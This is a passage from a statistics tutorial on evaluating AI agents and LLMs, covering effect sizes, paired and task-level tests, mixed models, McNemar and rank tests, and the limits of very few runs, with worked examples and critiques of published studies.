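Here MS is the mean square from the ANOVA table. For A, B and C, omega squared is 2 × (40 − 6.67) / (260 + 6.67) = 0.25, compared with an eta squared of 0.31. When F is below 1, omega squared is negative, and analysts usually report it as zero. Lakens considers the difference between the two measures small in most studies and recommends the eta measures for practical reasons. With only three to ten runs per system, the difference is large enough to justify reporting omega squared too.

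Cohen also proposed labels for eta squared: 0.01 for small, 0.06 for medium and 0.14 for large. Alqithami (2025), in *Forgetful but Faithful*, applied them to an experiment on how agents with limited memory should decide what to forget. These are four of the results for five forgetting policies:

| Score | Lowest and highest policy means | F | η² | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative coherence | 0.501 to 0.667 | 9.45 | 0.351 | Large |
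| Goal completion | 0.058 to 0.078 | 8.92 | 0.338 | Large |
| Social recall accuracy | 0.990 to 1.000 | 1.42 | 0.075 | Medium |
| Privacy preservation | 0.722 to 0.780 | 0.87 | 0.047 | Small |

Coherence and goal completion have almost the same eta squared, although the policies differ by 17 points on coherence and 2 points on goal completion. Alqithami takes the large values as a sign of "practically meaningful differences". The best policy completed about a third more goals than the worst, but every policy failed at more than 92% of them, which is hard to guess from an effect size described as "large".

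The two smaller effects may not exist. The published values imply 4 and 70 degrees of freedom, so eta squared would average 4 / 74 = 0.054 even if all five policies were equally good. The "small" effect on privacy is below that, and its omega squared is slightly negative. For the "medium" effect on social recall, omega squared is about 0.02, and the policies differ by at most one percentage point.

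### The probability that one run beats another

The *probability of superiority* is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one system scores higher than a randomly chosen run of the other. The Vargha–Delaney measure is a version that counts a tie as half a win, which suits scores that are whole numbers of tasks. A value of 0.5 means neither system tends to score higher.

To estimate the probability that a run of one system beats a run of another, the evaluator compares every run of one with every run of the other. Ten runs each of A and B make 100 pairs. B wins 77, ties 12 and loses 11. Each tie counts as half a win, so the probability for B against A is (77 + 6) / 100 = 0.83. It is 0.85 for C against A and 0.71 for C against B.

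If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, the probability can also be calculated from d as the area under the standard normal curve below d / √2. For A and B, 1.34 / √2 = 0.95, which again gives 0.83. The formula printed in Lakens's paper omits the √2 and would give 0.91, but the paper's worked example uses the correct formula.

Counting wins requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and it limits the influence of one disastrous run. *Metric Hub* (2026) warns that extreme values can strongly affect d in small samples. In the earlier example, an outage cuts C's lowest score from 47 to 17, which reduces C's lead over A from 4 tasks to 1 and d from 1.38 to 0.11. The probability that C beats A stays at 0.85, because the run that scored 47 already lost to every run of A. This probability does not reflect how badly a run fails, so a team worried about disastrous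 runs should also look at the worst scores.

Bedi and colleagues report such win rates beside their standardized effects. Multi-agent systems gathered information more efficiently than single-agent systems in 78.4% of pairings (d = 1.06), but diagnosed more accurately in only 52.9% (d = 0.05). The percentages are easier to grasp than the d values, and they show that better information gathering brought almost no gain in diagnostic accuracy.

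A developer can use the probability of superiority to see how often comparing one run of each system will favor the worse one. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka replaced one model with a larger one from the same family in three agents, again with 52 runs of each combination. The larger model raised the average AUC by 0.0091. This gain was 7.1 standard errors from zero, so the difference was real, but it was only 0.87 of the typical run-to-run standard deviation. Although that counts as "large" by Cohen's labels, the smaller model would still win 28% of the time in a comparison of one run of each. The upgrade also raised the cost per run about fifteenfold at list prices, and the gain in AUC shrank to 0.0027 on flights from the following year.

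Like d, this probability depends on what counts as one observation. B's chance of beating A is 0.83 for single runs over 100 tasks, and it would be about 0.97 for averages of four runs. It is 0.51 when each system attempts the same randomly chosen task once and ties count as half. A customer who sends one task at a time would hardly notice the difference between A and B, while a company that sends thousands would get about two more tasks solved per hundred with B.

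## When all systems attempt the same tasks

The run-level test gave p = 0.009 for B's lead over A, but that result applies only to these 100 tasks. The task is the unit of analysis for a claim about generalized accuracy. Since A and B attempted the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their scores task by task, which removes most of the variation caused by task difficulty.

### Testing the difference on each task

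For each task, the evaluator calculates each system's success rate over its ten runs, then subtracts A's rate from B's. If B solved a task in nine runs and A in seven, the difference is 0.2. A paired t-test then divides the mean of the 100 differences by its standard error.

The mean difference is 0.02, or two percentage points. The run scores don't determine how much the differences vary between tasks, so suppose their standard deviation is 0.20. The standard error is then 0.20 / √100 = 0.020, and t = 1.0 on 99 degrees of freedom.

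| Claim | Unit of analysis | Standard error | t | p | 95% interval for B's lead | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B solves more of these 100 tasks | Run | 0.67 points | 3.0 | 0.009 | 0.6 to 3.4 points | 1.34 |
| B solves more tasks like these | Task | 2.0 points | 1.0 | 0.32 | −2.0 to 6.0 points | 0.10 |

Both results are correct. B is very probably better on this benchmark, but the benchmark has too few tasks to show whether B is better at this kind of work. Both values of d are the same two-point gap, divided by 1.49 points in the first row and by 20 points in the second.

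The mean and standard deviation would be the same if B always solved three tasks that A always failed, A always solved one that B always failed, and the systems tied on the other 96. Four disagreements are weak evidence about other tasks, as were the two in the earlier example.

Pairing A's and B's averages by task gives a standard error of 2.0 points. Treating the averages as if they came from different tasks would give about 6.8 points, and reducing that to 2.0 without pairing would take more than eleven times as many tasks. Pairing helps this much because A and B mostly succeed and fail on the same tasks, with a correlation of about 0.91 between their task averages. If each system makes only one pass/fail attempt per task, the usual paired test is McNemar's.

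### How runs and tasks contribute to the uncertainty

The observed difference on a task is the true difference between the systems' success probabilities plus run-to-run noise. The true difference varies across tasks because B may be better at some and worse at others. Its variance is the *task-by-system variance*, σ_D². Both systems contribute noise, so the noise variance on an average task is σ_A² + σ_B² for one run and (σ_A² + σ_B²) / K for the average of K runs.

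The true differences and the noise are independent, so their variances add. Averaging over N independent tasks divides the sum by N:

Var(mean difference) = σ_D² / N + (σ_A² + σ_B²) / (N × K)

The run scores of A and B have variances of 1.33 and 3.11, which sum to 4.44. With 100 tasks, one task is one percentage point, so the second term is 4.44 / K, in squared percentage points, if outcomes on different tasks are independent within a run. Ten runs gave a standard error of 2.0 points, so the total variance was 4.00. Subtracting 0.44 for run noise leaves 3.56 for the first term, and the total variance for K runs is 3.56 + 4.44 / K.

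| Runs of each system | Standard error for these tasks | Standard error for similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.3 | 1.9 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.9 |

When a claim extends to similar tasks beyond those tested, the first few runs of each task improve precision, but further runs add almost nothing. Adding new tasks reduces both variance terms. With 1,000 attempts per system, the standard error would be 2.0 points for ten runs over 100 tasks but only 0.9 for one run over 1,000 similar tasks. Detecting a two-point difference with 80% power would take about 785 tasks with ten runs each, or 1,570 tasks with one run each. The single-run design needs twice as many tasks but a fifth of the attempts. However, new agent tasks can cost far more to build than to run, so repeating existing tasks may still be the cheaper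 way to gain some precision.

### What pairing and averaging gain in practice

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured these components for more than 100,000 pairs of models, calling run-to-run variation "prediction noise" and variation due to the choice of questions "data noise". In these comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise, so averaging repeated answers could make the test much more sensitive.

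For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these typical values for models that solve about half the problems:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Observed difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

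Wang describes the last column as the minimum detectable difference, but a true difference of that size would give only about 50% power. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times as large.

Another example compares two versions of a coding model, trained from the same starting point, on SWE-Bench-Verified. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged the results from five successive stages of training, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. Data noise in this comparison was about a sixth of prediction noise. At that ratio, averaging five answers should multiply the number of standard errors by about 2.1, which is close to the observed increase. However, the five results came from slightly different models, so they are not repeated runs of one fixed system.

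Averaging over runs helps less for A and B. Their data noise is 1.9 points and their prediction noise is 2.1 points for one run, so even unlimited runs would reduce the standard error by only a third. Repeated runs should therefore be most useful for comparing close variants, such as the same agent before and after a small prompt change. These variants tend to have similar success probabilities on each task, which keeps the task-by-system variance low.

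Many published comparisons report one answer per task and no paired results. Wang's rule of thumb for these is that the standard error of the difference is about √(p(1 − p) / N), where p is a model's accuracy and N is the number of tasks. At 50% accuracy, this is 2.2 points for 500 tasks and 5.0 points for 100. The rule follows from assuming that two systems have the same success probability on any given task, and that these probabilities cluster near 0 and 1 across tasks. It fits most of the data but fails for some pairs, including some on multiple-choice tests where models score near chance. For A and B it would give 5.0 points instead of the correct 2.8, because both systems are unusually consistent.

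Lowering the temperature does not remove this uncertainty. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that prediction noise dominated at temperature 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how this can happen. If a model's probability of answering a true/false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variance between questions is 1/12. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become 1 and the rest become 0, which raises that variance to 1/4. Averaging repeated runs can reduce prediction noise at the higher temperature, but at temperature 0 the answers no longer vary, so only adding questions would reduce the uncertainty.

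Task-level results also give a better estimate of run-to-run variance. The evaluator can calculate the variance of each task's results over the runs and add these variances, instead of using the variance of a few run scores. In a simulation of five runs over 100 tasks, each with an even chance of success, Wang found that the estimate from run scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from task results. A pilot of three or five runs can therefore be much more informative than its run scores alone. The task-level estimate is valid only when no fault has affected a whole run.

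As with the ICC, run noise inflates the estimate of the variance between tasks. For A and B, the variance of the observed task differences would overstate the task-by-system variance by 62% with two runs and 12% with ten. Wang subtracts the estimated noise and found that, without this step, the estimates had a typical error of 70% in a test with five answers per question. This correction is only for separating task-by-system variance from run noise. The paired t-test should use the uncorrected variance, because run noise is part of the uncertainty in the difference.

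Miller had already recommended paired tests and averaged answers, and gives the standard error of the difference in a form that works with published summaries:

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on the same questions. If their standard errors are equal, pairing reduces the variance by a fraction r. Miller states that a correlation of 0.5 reduces it by a third, but the formula gives a half. With a reduction of a half, the paper's worked example on detecting a three-point difference needs about 727 questions instead of 969.

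### Tasks that come in groups

The paired test assumes that the tasks are independent. Tasks from one code repository may share a programming language, a testing method and obscure conventions, so a system that does well on one may do well on all of them. These tasks provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks.

Clustered standard errors allow for this. Miller's version for paired comparisons subtracts the mean difference, d̄, from the difference on each task, dᵢ, adds these deviations within each group, and squares the total for each group:

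SE = (1 / N) × √[Σ over groups (Σ over tasks in the group (dᵢ − d̄))²]

If the deviations within a group tend to have the same sign, they add up and increase the standard error. If they are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error.

Miller calculated standard errors with and without clustering for the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, clustering roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62, and on RACE-H, another reading test, it rose from 0.46 to 0.51. The increase may be smaller for a difference between two models than for a single score, because subtraction removes any difficulty that affects both models equally.

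Suppose the 100 tasks for A and B came from 20 repositories, with five tasks each, and the differences within a repository had a correlation of 0.25. The variance of the mean difference would be 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 times as large. The standard error would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 points, and t would fall from 1.0 to 0.7.

With few groups, the formula slightly underestimates the standard error (by about a tenth with five groups), and p-values based on the normal distribution are unreliable. If the groups are equal in size, a paired t-test on the group averages avoids both problems.

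In *Gubernaut*, Sharma (2026) used paired tests in two experiments on a control layer of the same name, which is meant to keep an agent's replies calm when users are hostile. One experiment used 17 separate messages with three repetitions each, with and without the control layer, and Sharma tested the 17 paired differences. The other used five scripted conversations of ten turns each. Sharma counted each conversation once, because treating the 50 turns as independent would have exaggerated the evidence. In these conversations, the control layer made GPT-5.5's replies 0.22 points calmer on a five-point scale (t = 4.5, 4 degrees of freedom, p = 0.011). Even the five conversations may not be fully independent, since the fifth repeats the structure of the fourth.

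### Three or more systems, and runs in blocks

Repeated-measures ANOVA extends the paired test to more than two systems. It divides the variation in the task averages into a part for systems, a part for tasks and a part for the interaction between them. The interaction is the error term, because it measures how much the differences between systems change from task to task. With only A and B, the calculation is:

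| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Tasks | 43.98 | 99 | 0.44 |
| Systems × tasks | 1.98 | 99 | 0.02 |

F is 0.02 / 0.02 = 1.0, and p is 0.32. With two systems, this test is equivalent to the paired t-test, and F equals t². Tasks account for about 96% of the variation in this table. A one-way ANOVA on the same 200 averages would include the task variation in the error term, giving F = 0.09 and p = 0.77.

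With A, B and C, F has 2 and 198 degrees of freedom, and the test also assumes *sphericity*, which means that the difference between two systems has the same variance across tasks for every pair. Agent comparisons can easily violate this. If A and B use the same model and C uses another, A and B will probably succeed on similar tasks, so the difference between them will vary less than the difference between either of them and C.

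If the standard deviation of the task differences is 0.20 for A–B and 0.40 for both A–C and B–C, the nominal 5% test gives a false positive about 6% of the time. With three systems and this many tasks, the rate can't exceed about 8%, but it can go higher with more systems. The Greenhouse–Geisser correction multiplies both degrees of freedom by a factor, ε, which is 1 when sphericity holds and smaller when it does not. Here ε is 0.69, so the degrees of freedom fall to about 1.4 and 137. The evaluator can also skip the omnibus test and run a paired t-test for each pair, with Holm's correction. Each test uses the variance of its own pair, so it doesn't require sphericity. Friedman's test is a rank-based alternative.

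The same methods apply to runs in blocks, with the block in place of the task, although the result still applies only to these 100 tasks. If a server update halfway through the blocks in the earlier example raised every later score by two tasks, Welch's test on the twenty run scores of A and B would typically give t = 2.4 and p = 0.03. The paired test on the ten differences within blocks removes the shift and gives t = 3.0 on 9 degrees of freedom, with p = 0.015. Without the update, Welch's test would have given p = 0.009, so pairing by block loses a little power when conditions are stable.

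### Tasks as a random sample

Psychologists who study language faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They often tested many people on one set of words, found a significant difference between two types of word, and concluded that it applied to language in general. Herbert Clark argued against this practice in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarizes his argument that words have their own peculiarities, just as people do. A test that allows only for differences between people therefore can't show that a result would hold for new words.

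In an agent benchmark, tasks correspond to words and runs to people. The experiments that Clark's critics and defenders discussed often used different words in each condition, so one condition could have had easier words. In the benchmark, all systems attempt the same tasks, so overall task difficulty cancels out when systems are compared, but the task-by-system variance remains.

That variance is enough to make the run-level test very misleading about similar tasks. Suppose A and B had the same generalized accuracy and the variances in the example. Their accuracies would still differ somewhat on any particular set of 100 tasks, and the run-level test would be significant almost half the time with ten runs of each system and nearly three quarters of the time with 40. Those differences would be real on the benchmark but would not generalize to similar tasks. Forster and Dickinson's *More on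 the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* likewise reports, from simulations, that tests allowing for only one source of variation could exceed their intended error rate at least tenfold in extreme cases.

Clark's solution was to combine the F statistic by people, F₁, with the F statistic by words, F₂, into a single value:

min F′ = (F₁ × F₂) / (F₁ + F₂)

For A and B, F₁ is 9.0 by run and F₂ is 1.0 by task, so min F′ is 0.9. Min F′ is slightly lower than the task-level F because it counts run noise twice. Forster and Dickinson found that it is very conservative when either of the other sources of variation is small. Many researchers instead required F₁ and F₂ to be significant separately, but Barr and colleagues explain that this can still give too many false positives, because neither test controls for both sources. Baayen's *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* recommends replacing the separate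 tests with multilevel (mixed) models.

A mixed model estimates all the sources of variation together. For system i on task j in run k, a simple version is:

score_ijk = μ + β_i + u_j + w_ij + e_ijk

Here μ is the average score and β_i is the effect of the system. The system effects are *fixed* because the evaluator wants to compare these particular systems. The task's difficulty, u_j, and its particular effect on the system, w_ij, are *random* because the tasks represent a larger population. Statisticians call u_j a random intercept and w_ij a random slope. The model estimates the variance of each random term. Finally, e_ijk is run noise.

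Leaving out the random slope brings back Clark's problem. A model fitted to all 2,000 attempts by A and B with only a random intercept for tasks would give a standard error of about 0.8 points, with t = 2.5 and p = 0.01. It would appear to treat tasks as a random sample, but its result would be close to that of the run-level test. With the random slope added, the standard error is again 2.0 points and the p-value is 0.32. Barr and colleagues warn that models with only random intercepts can have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates in designs of this kind. They say a random slope is necessary whenever there is more than one observation for each combination of item and condition. With a single run of each system, run noise and the task-by-system effect can't be separated, so a random intercept is enough.

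This may explain a discrepancy in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. The best human reviewer and GPT-5.2 differed in factual correctness with p = 0.046 in a paired test with one average per paper, but with p < 0.001 in a logistic mixed model of the individual review comments. The paper attributes this to the greater power of modeling individual comments. But the model has only a random intercept for papers, so it assumes the gap between the two reviewers is the same on every paper, apart from random noise. If the gap varies, the smaller p-value is at least partly a result of this wrong assumption, and the paired result is safer.

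Mixed models are more useful when the design is unbalanced. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) used one instead of ANOVA because its datasets contained very different numbers of queries and the queries within a dataset were related. For a balanced comparison of two systems, a paired t-test on the task averages also tests whether the difference extends to similar tasks, and it is easier to do correctly.

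### Mixed models for pass/fail results

A linear model can predict success probabilities below 0 or above 1. A logistic mixed model avoids this by adding the effects on the log-odds scale, log(p / (1 − p)). It expresses the difference between two systems as an *odds ratio*. An odds ratio of 2 would raise the probability of success from 50% to 67% on one task but from 99% to 99.5% on another. To report the difference in percentage points, the evaluator has to convert the model's estimates to probabilities and average the differences over the tasks.

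*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports odds ratios from such models for repeated runs of the same prompts with and without web search. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) uses a logistic model to compare LLMs that answered yes/no questions about 200 papers, with the paper as a random effect and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the baseline. Four LLMs did not differ significantly from the baseline. However, the outcome variable is the answer itself, so the test compares how often the LLMs said yes. Two LLMs could say yes equally often while disagreeing about many of the papers.

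Keller and colleagues fitted these models to results from 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. According to NIST, the estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to plain averages but had narrower confidence intervals. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, usually including that task difficulty is normally distributed on the log-odds scale. A benchmark with a group of broken tasks that no system can solve would not fit that assumption well.

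The statistical models also show whether a benchmark needs more tasks or more runs. The LLMs averaged about 83% on two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. On word problems about simple tables, their scores varied more between questions and less between repeated attempts at the same question than they did on questions about logical validity. Extra runs would therefore improve the estimate more for the logic questions, while the table problems would benefit mainly from new questions.

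### When one-way ANOVA is conservative

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (April 2026), Yagubyan measured how similarly agents behave when they repeat a task. Six models attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, ten times each. For each model and task, Yagubyan compared every pair of runs and averaged the results into two scores. One measures whether the agent called the same tools in the same order, and the other whether it gave them the same arguments, such as dates and search terms.

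Yagubyan compared the models with one-way ANOVA. Tool order differed significantly between models (F = 3.52, p = 0.003), while arguments did not (F = 1.61, p = 0.15). Yagubyan acknowledges that a mixed model with tasks as a random effect would be more appropriate, but calls the simpler ANOVA "conservative but adequate".

The ANOVA is conservative for comparing models if they all attempt the same tasks and tend to be consistent on the same ones. Differences between tasks then inflate the error term, as they did in the one-way ANOVA of A and B. The significant result for tool order is therefore more credible. The non-significant result for arguments is less informative, because a test that removed the task differences might have found a difference between models. The paper nevertheless uses that result to argue that clearer instructions improve consistency more than changing the model does.

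The evidence about instructions has the opposite problem. Four of the 19 tasks were deliberately vague, and agents' arguments were less consistent on them (t = 3.34, p = 0.001). That t matches a test that counts each task once per model, which gives about 125 observations from only 19 tasks. If the same tasks are difficult for different models, those observations are not independent and the p-value is too small. With the task as the unit of analysis, the published effect size implies a p-value of about 0.004 if a task's scores are uncorrelated across models, 0.10 if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.2 if it is 1. The paper attributes most of the variation in arguments to the tasks, which suggests that the correlation is not close to zero.

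The published statistics also make it unclear which data the tests used. Six models and 19 tasks make 114 combinations, but the t of 8.41 and d of 0.75 for the difference between the two consistency scores imply about 125. The ANOVA results also fit seven models better than six. The tests therefore seem to include some results from a seventh model, although the paper says it excluded o1, which attempted only seven tasks. If so, the models did not all attempt the same tasks, and a model could look better or worse because its tasks were easier or harder. Even the comparison of models might then not be "conservative".

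## When scores are pass/fail, skewed, constant or few

The run scores of A, B and C suit t-tests well, but many agent evaluations produce data that fit them less well, such as one pass or fail per task, running times with a few very large values, or three identical run scores. Other tests can handle such data, but most don't test whether two means are equal.

### One pass or fail per task

McNemar's test compares two systems that each attempted the same tasks once. It uses only the *discordant* tasks, which exactly one of the systems solved. If the systems are equally good, each discordant task is as likely to favour one as the other. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) reports two methods with discordant results on 9 of 20 problems, where one method alone is correct on 8 and the other alone on 1. The chance that nine fair coin tosses split 8–1 or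 9–0 in either direction is 20 / 512, so p = 0.039.

Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work through a command line, used this test in their own experiments. They ran three coding agents (mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands) with two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, on two sets of software faults. Every configuration attempted each task once. These are four of their twelve comparisons, with Holm's correction over all twelve:

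| Comparison | Tasks | Solved only by first | Solved only by second | Lead of first | p | Holm p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent, Flash | 80 | 17 | 3 | 17.5 points | 0.0026 | 0.023 |
| OpenHands and mini-SWE-agent, Flash | 80 | 16 | 8 | 10.0 points | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| SWE-agent and OpenHands, Flash | 300 | 25 | 4 | 7.0 points | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands, Pro | 300 | 22 | 10 | 4.0 points | 0.0501 | 0.40 |

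The seven-point lead is significant but the ten-point lead is not, because a 25–4 split is much less likely to occur by chance than a 16–8 split.

The exact test is conservative because its p-value can take only a limited set of values. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends the *mid-p* version, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. This version would lower the uncorrected p-value in the last row from 0.0501 to about 0.035. The evaluator should choose the version in advance, because the choice can change whether a result this close to the threshold is significant.

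Cochran's Q extends McNemar's test to three or more systems:

Q = k(k − 1) × Σ(Cⱼ − C̄)² / ΣRᵢ(k − Rᵢ)

Here k is the number of systems, Cⱼ is the number of tasks that system j solved, C̄ is the mean of the Cⱼ, and Rᵢ is the number of systems that solved task i. Tasks that all or none of the systems solved add nothing to the denominator. With Flash on the 80 tasks, the three agents solved 47, 55 and 61, and the published counts imply that they disagreed on 28. Q is therefore 592 / 56 = 10.57. Under the null hypothesis, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives p = 0.005. Bin and colleagues found a significant Q for both models on both benchmarks, but only four of the twelve pairwise comparisons were significant after Holm's correction.

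Like the paired t-test, these tests already allow for run-to-run noise when the claim is about similar tasks, unless something affects a whole run. But with one run per system, the evaluator can't tell which disagreements would recur. In *CausalOdyssey*, removing an agent that could not affect the ranking still changed the outcome for 57 of 624 patients. In the survey, mini-SWE-agent solved 13 of the 300 tasks only with Pro and another 13 only with Flash. The two models might have different strengths, or two runs of the same model might disagree just as often.

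Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* that disagreement of this size is normal. They tested whether a diagnosis of the fault helps five coding agents on 300 tasks, and repeated many of the runs. Repeated runs of the same configuration differed by at most 7 in the number of tasks solved but disagreed on 12 to 73 individual tasks. To check that their result did not depend on a lucky run, they compared every run with the diagnosis to every run of the same agent and model without it. All 55 comparisons were significant under McNemar's test after a Bonferroni correction.

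These 55 tests reuse the same runs, so they are not 55 independent confirmations. For one of the two models, every comparison also relied on a single run without the diagnosis. When both systems have several runs, the paired t-test on each task's average result is simpler and uses all the data.

### Skewed costs and running times

On the 80-task benchmark, mini-SWE-agent took a mean of 476 seconds per task with either DeepSeek model, but its median time was 305 seconds with Flash and 406 with Pro. A few very slow tasks raised Flash's mean to match Pro's. A team that pays for computing time needs the mean, because it determines the bill, while the median better describes a typical wait. The evaluator has to decide which matters before choosing a test.

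| Test | Data | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Welch's t-test | Two independent groups | The means are equal |
| Permutation test | Two independent groups | The distributions are identical |
| Mann–Whitney | Two independent groups | A value from either group is equally likely to be the higher one |
| Kruskal–Wallis | Three or more independent groups | No group tends to have higher values than the others |
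| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Two systems on the same tasks | The differences are symmetric around zero |
| Friedman | Three or more systems on the same tasks | Within a task, every ranking of the systems is equally likely |

A *permutation test* shuffles the system labels and counts how often the shuffled data give a difference at least as large as the observed one. There are 184,756 ways to divide the twenty run scores of A and B into two groups of ten, and 2,210 of them give a difference of two tasks or more, so p = 0.012. The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. However, its null hypothesis is that the distributions are identical, so a difference in spread can also produce a small p-value, especially when one system has more runs. Using Welch's t instead of the raw difference largely solves this problem.

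The other four new tests in the table replace the values with ranks, which stops a few extreme values from dominating the result, but they generally don't compare means. Some guides, including *Fundamentals of Nonparametric Statistical Tests for Dental Clinical Research*, describe Mann–Whitney as a test of medians, which is correct only if the two distributions have the same shape and spread.

Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, used simulations to compare the Mann–Whitney test with Welch's t-test. In one example, two strongly skewed distributions had equal means and equal medians, but their standard deviations differed by 10%. With 1,000 observations in each group, Mann–Whitney gave p < 0.05 in 99% of the experiments, and Welch's t-test in 5.1%. Mann–Whitney had correctly detected that a value from one distribution had a 56% chance of being lower than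 a value from the other, but a researcher would have been wrong to interpret this as a difference in average cost.

A rank test for paired data must account for the pairing. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Ashrafi, 2026) compared six arrangements of code-writing agents, from a single model call to a team with an analyst, coder, tester and debugger. Ashrafi ran each arrangement on the 164 programming problems in HumanEval with two GPT-4o models and measured the complexity of the programs. The six programs for a problem are not independent, which ruled out one-way ANOVA and Kruskal–Wallis. Repeated-measures ANOVA allows for pairing, but Ashrafi expected counts and right-skewed values and chose Friedman's test instead.

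Friedman's test ranks the six programs within each problem and compares the arrangements' total ranks. It found significant differences for all five complexity measures with both models. Ashrafi then compared all 15 pairs of arrangements using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction. The same nine pairs differed every time, and each paired an arrangement from one group of three with an arrangement from the other three. With GPT-4o, the median program had 5 lines in one group and 8 in the other.

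Within the simpler group, the non-significant differences are weak evidence that the arrangements are alike. The usual Wilcoxon test drops ties, and with the smaller model these three arrangements wrote identical programs for 73.8% of the problems, which leaves at most 43 problems for each test. The identical programs are much better evidence of similarity than the p-values. Every arrangement wrote only one program per problem, at temperature 0, so the study can't estimate run-to-run variation. Ashrafi's pass rates differed by up to about seven points from those in an earlier study of the same arrangements and model versions, although a change in how the software extracted the code may explain part of the difference.

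The *bootstrap* gives an interval for almost any quantity, including a median or the cost per solved task. It draws thousands of new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the quantity for each, and takes the middle 95% of the results. The evaluator must resample whatever counts as one observation, such as runs or tasks, and keep both systems' results for a task together. With few observations, the intervals are too narrow. A bootstrap interval for the difference between two systems with three runs each is typically about three fifths as wide as Welch's.

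### Why moderate samples rarely need a rank test

Skewed data don't always require a rank test. *Parametric versus non-parametric statistics in the analysis of randomized trials* notes that the t-test does not inflate the false-positive rate when data are not normal. In Fagerland's simulations, Welch's test gave false positives about 4% of the time with ten observations per group and close to 5% with 25 or more, averaged over many skewed distributions. Fagerland recommends t-tests for comparing means in large studies, even when data are heavily skewed.

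The two groups in these simulations always had the same size and skewness, so much of the distortion cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. However, in De Winter's simulations, described earlier, Welch's test gave too many false positives with skewed data. *Optimal sample size planning for the Wilcoxon‐Mann‐Whitney test* advises against t-tests for very skewed or heavy-tailed data, especially in small samples. With ten or more runs of each system and no extreme outliers, Welch's test is still a reasonable default, and a permutation test is a useful check.

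For A, B and C, the choice between Mann–Whitney and Welch's test hardly matters. Mann–Whitney gives p-values of about 0.012 for A–B, 0.008 for A–C and 0.12 for B–C, compared with 0.009, 0.011 and 0.17 from Welch's test. Welch's test also provides a confidence interval for the difference in mean tasks solved.

The choice of test matters more when a result is near the significance threshold, as the clarity result is in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*. That paper uses the t-test as its primary analysis and also reports the rank test. Trying several tests and reporting only the smallest p-value would raise the false-positive rate.

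### Very few runs

With three runs each of two systems, an exact two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.10. There are only 20 ways to divide the six scores into two groups of three. Even if every run of one system beats every run of the other, two of these divisions are that extreme, one in each direction, so the p-value is 2 / 20 = 0.10.

| Runs of each system | Ways to divide the scores | Smallest possible two-sided p |
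|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |
| 7 | 3,432 | 0.0006 |

Four runs of each system are enough to reach the 5% level in a single comparison. Comparing all pairs of three systems lowers the Bonferroni threshold to 0.0167, so each system needs five runs. Holm's method has the same first threshold, so it doesn't help here. For all 45 pairs of ten systems, the threshold is 0.0011, and each system needs seven runs.

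Mann–Whitney has the same limits because it is a permutation test on ranks. McNemar's test has a similar limit. Even if every discordant task favours the same system, the p-value falls below 0.05 only when there are six or more such tasks (2/64 = 0.031 for six).

When there are few runs, an omnibus test can be significant even though no pairwise test can be. With three runs of each of three systems, Kruskal–Wallis can reach p = 0.004 if the systems' scores don't overlap, but no pairwise permutation test on the same data can give a p-value below 0.10.

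A t-test has no such lower limit on its p-value. In the study of Traditional Chinese Medicine by Liu, Qi and colleagues, a t-test comparing three runs with three runs gave p = 0.0009. A permutation test on the same six run means could not have given a p-value below 0.10. The t-test assumes that run means are normally distributed, and three runs are far too few to check this. The result may still be right, but the data alone are much weaker evidence for it than the p-value suggests.

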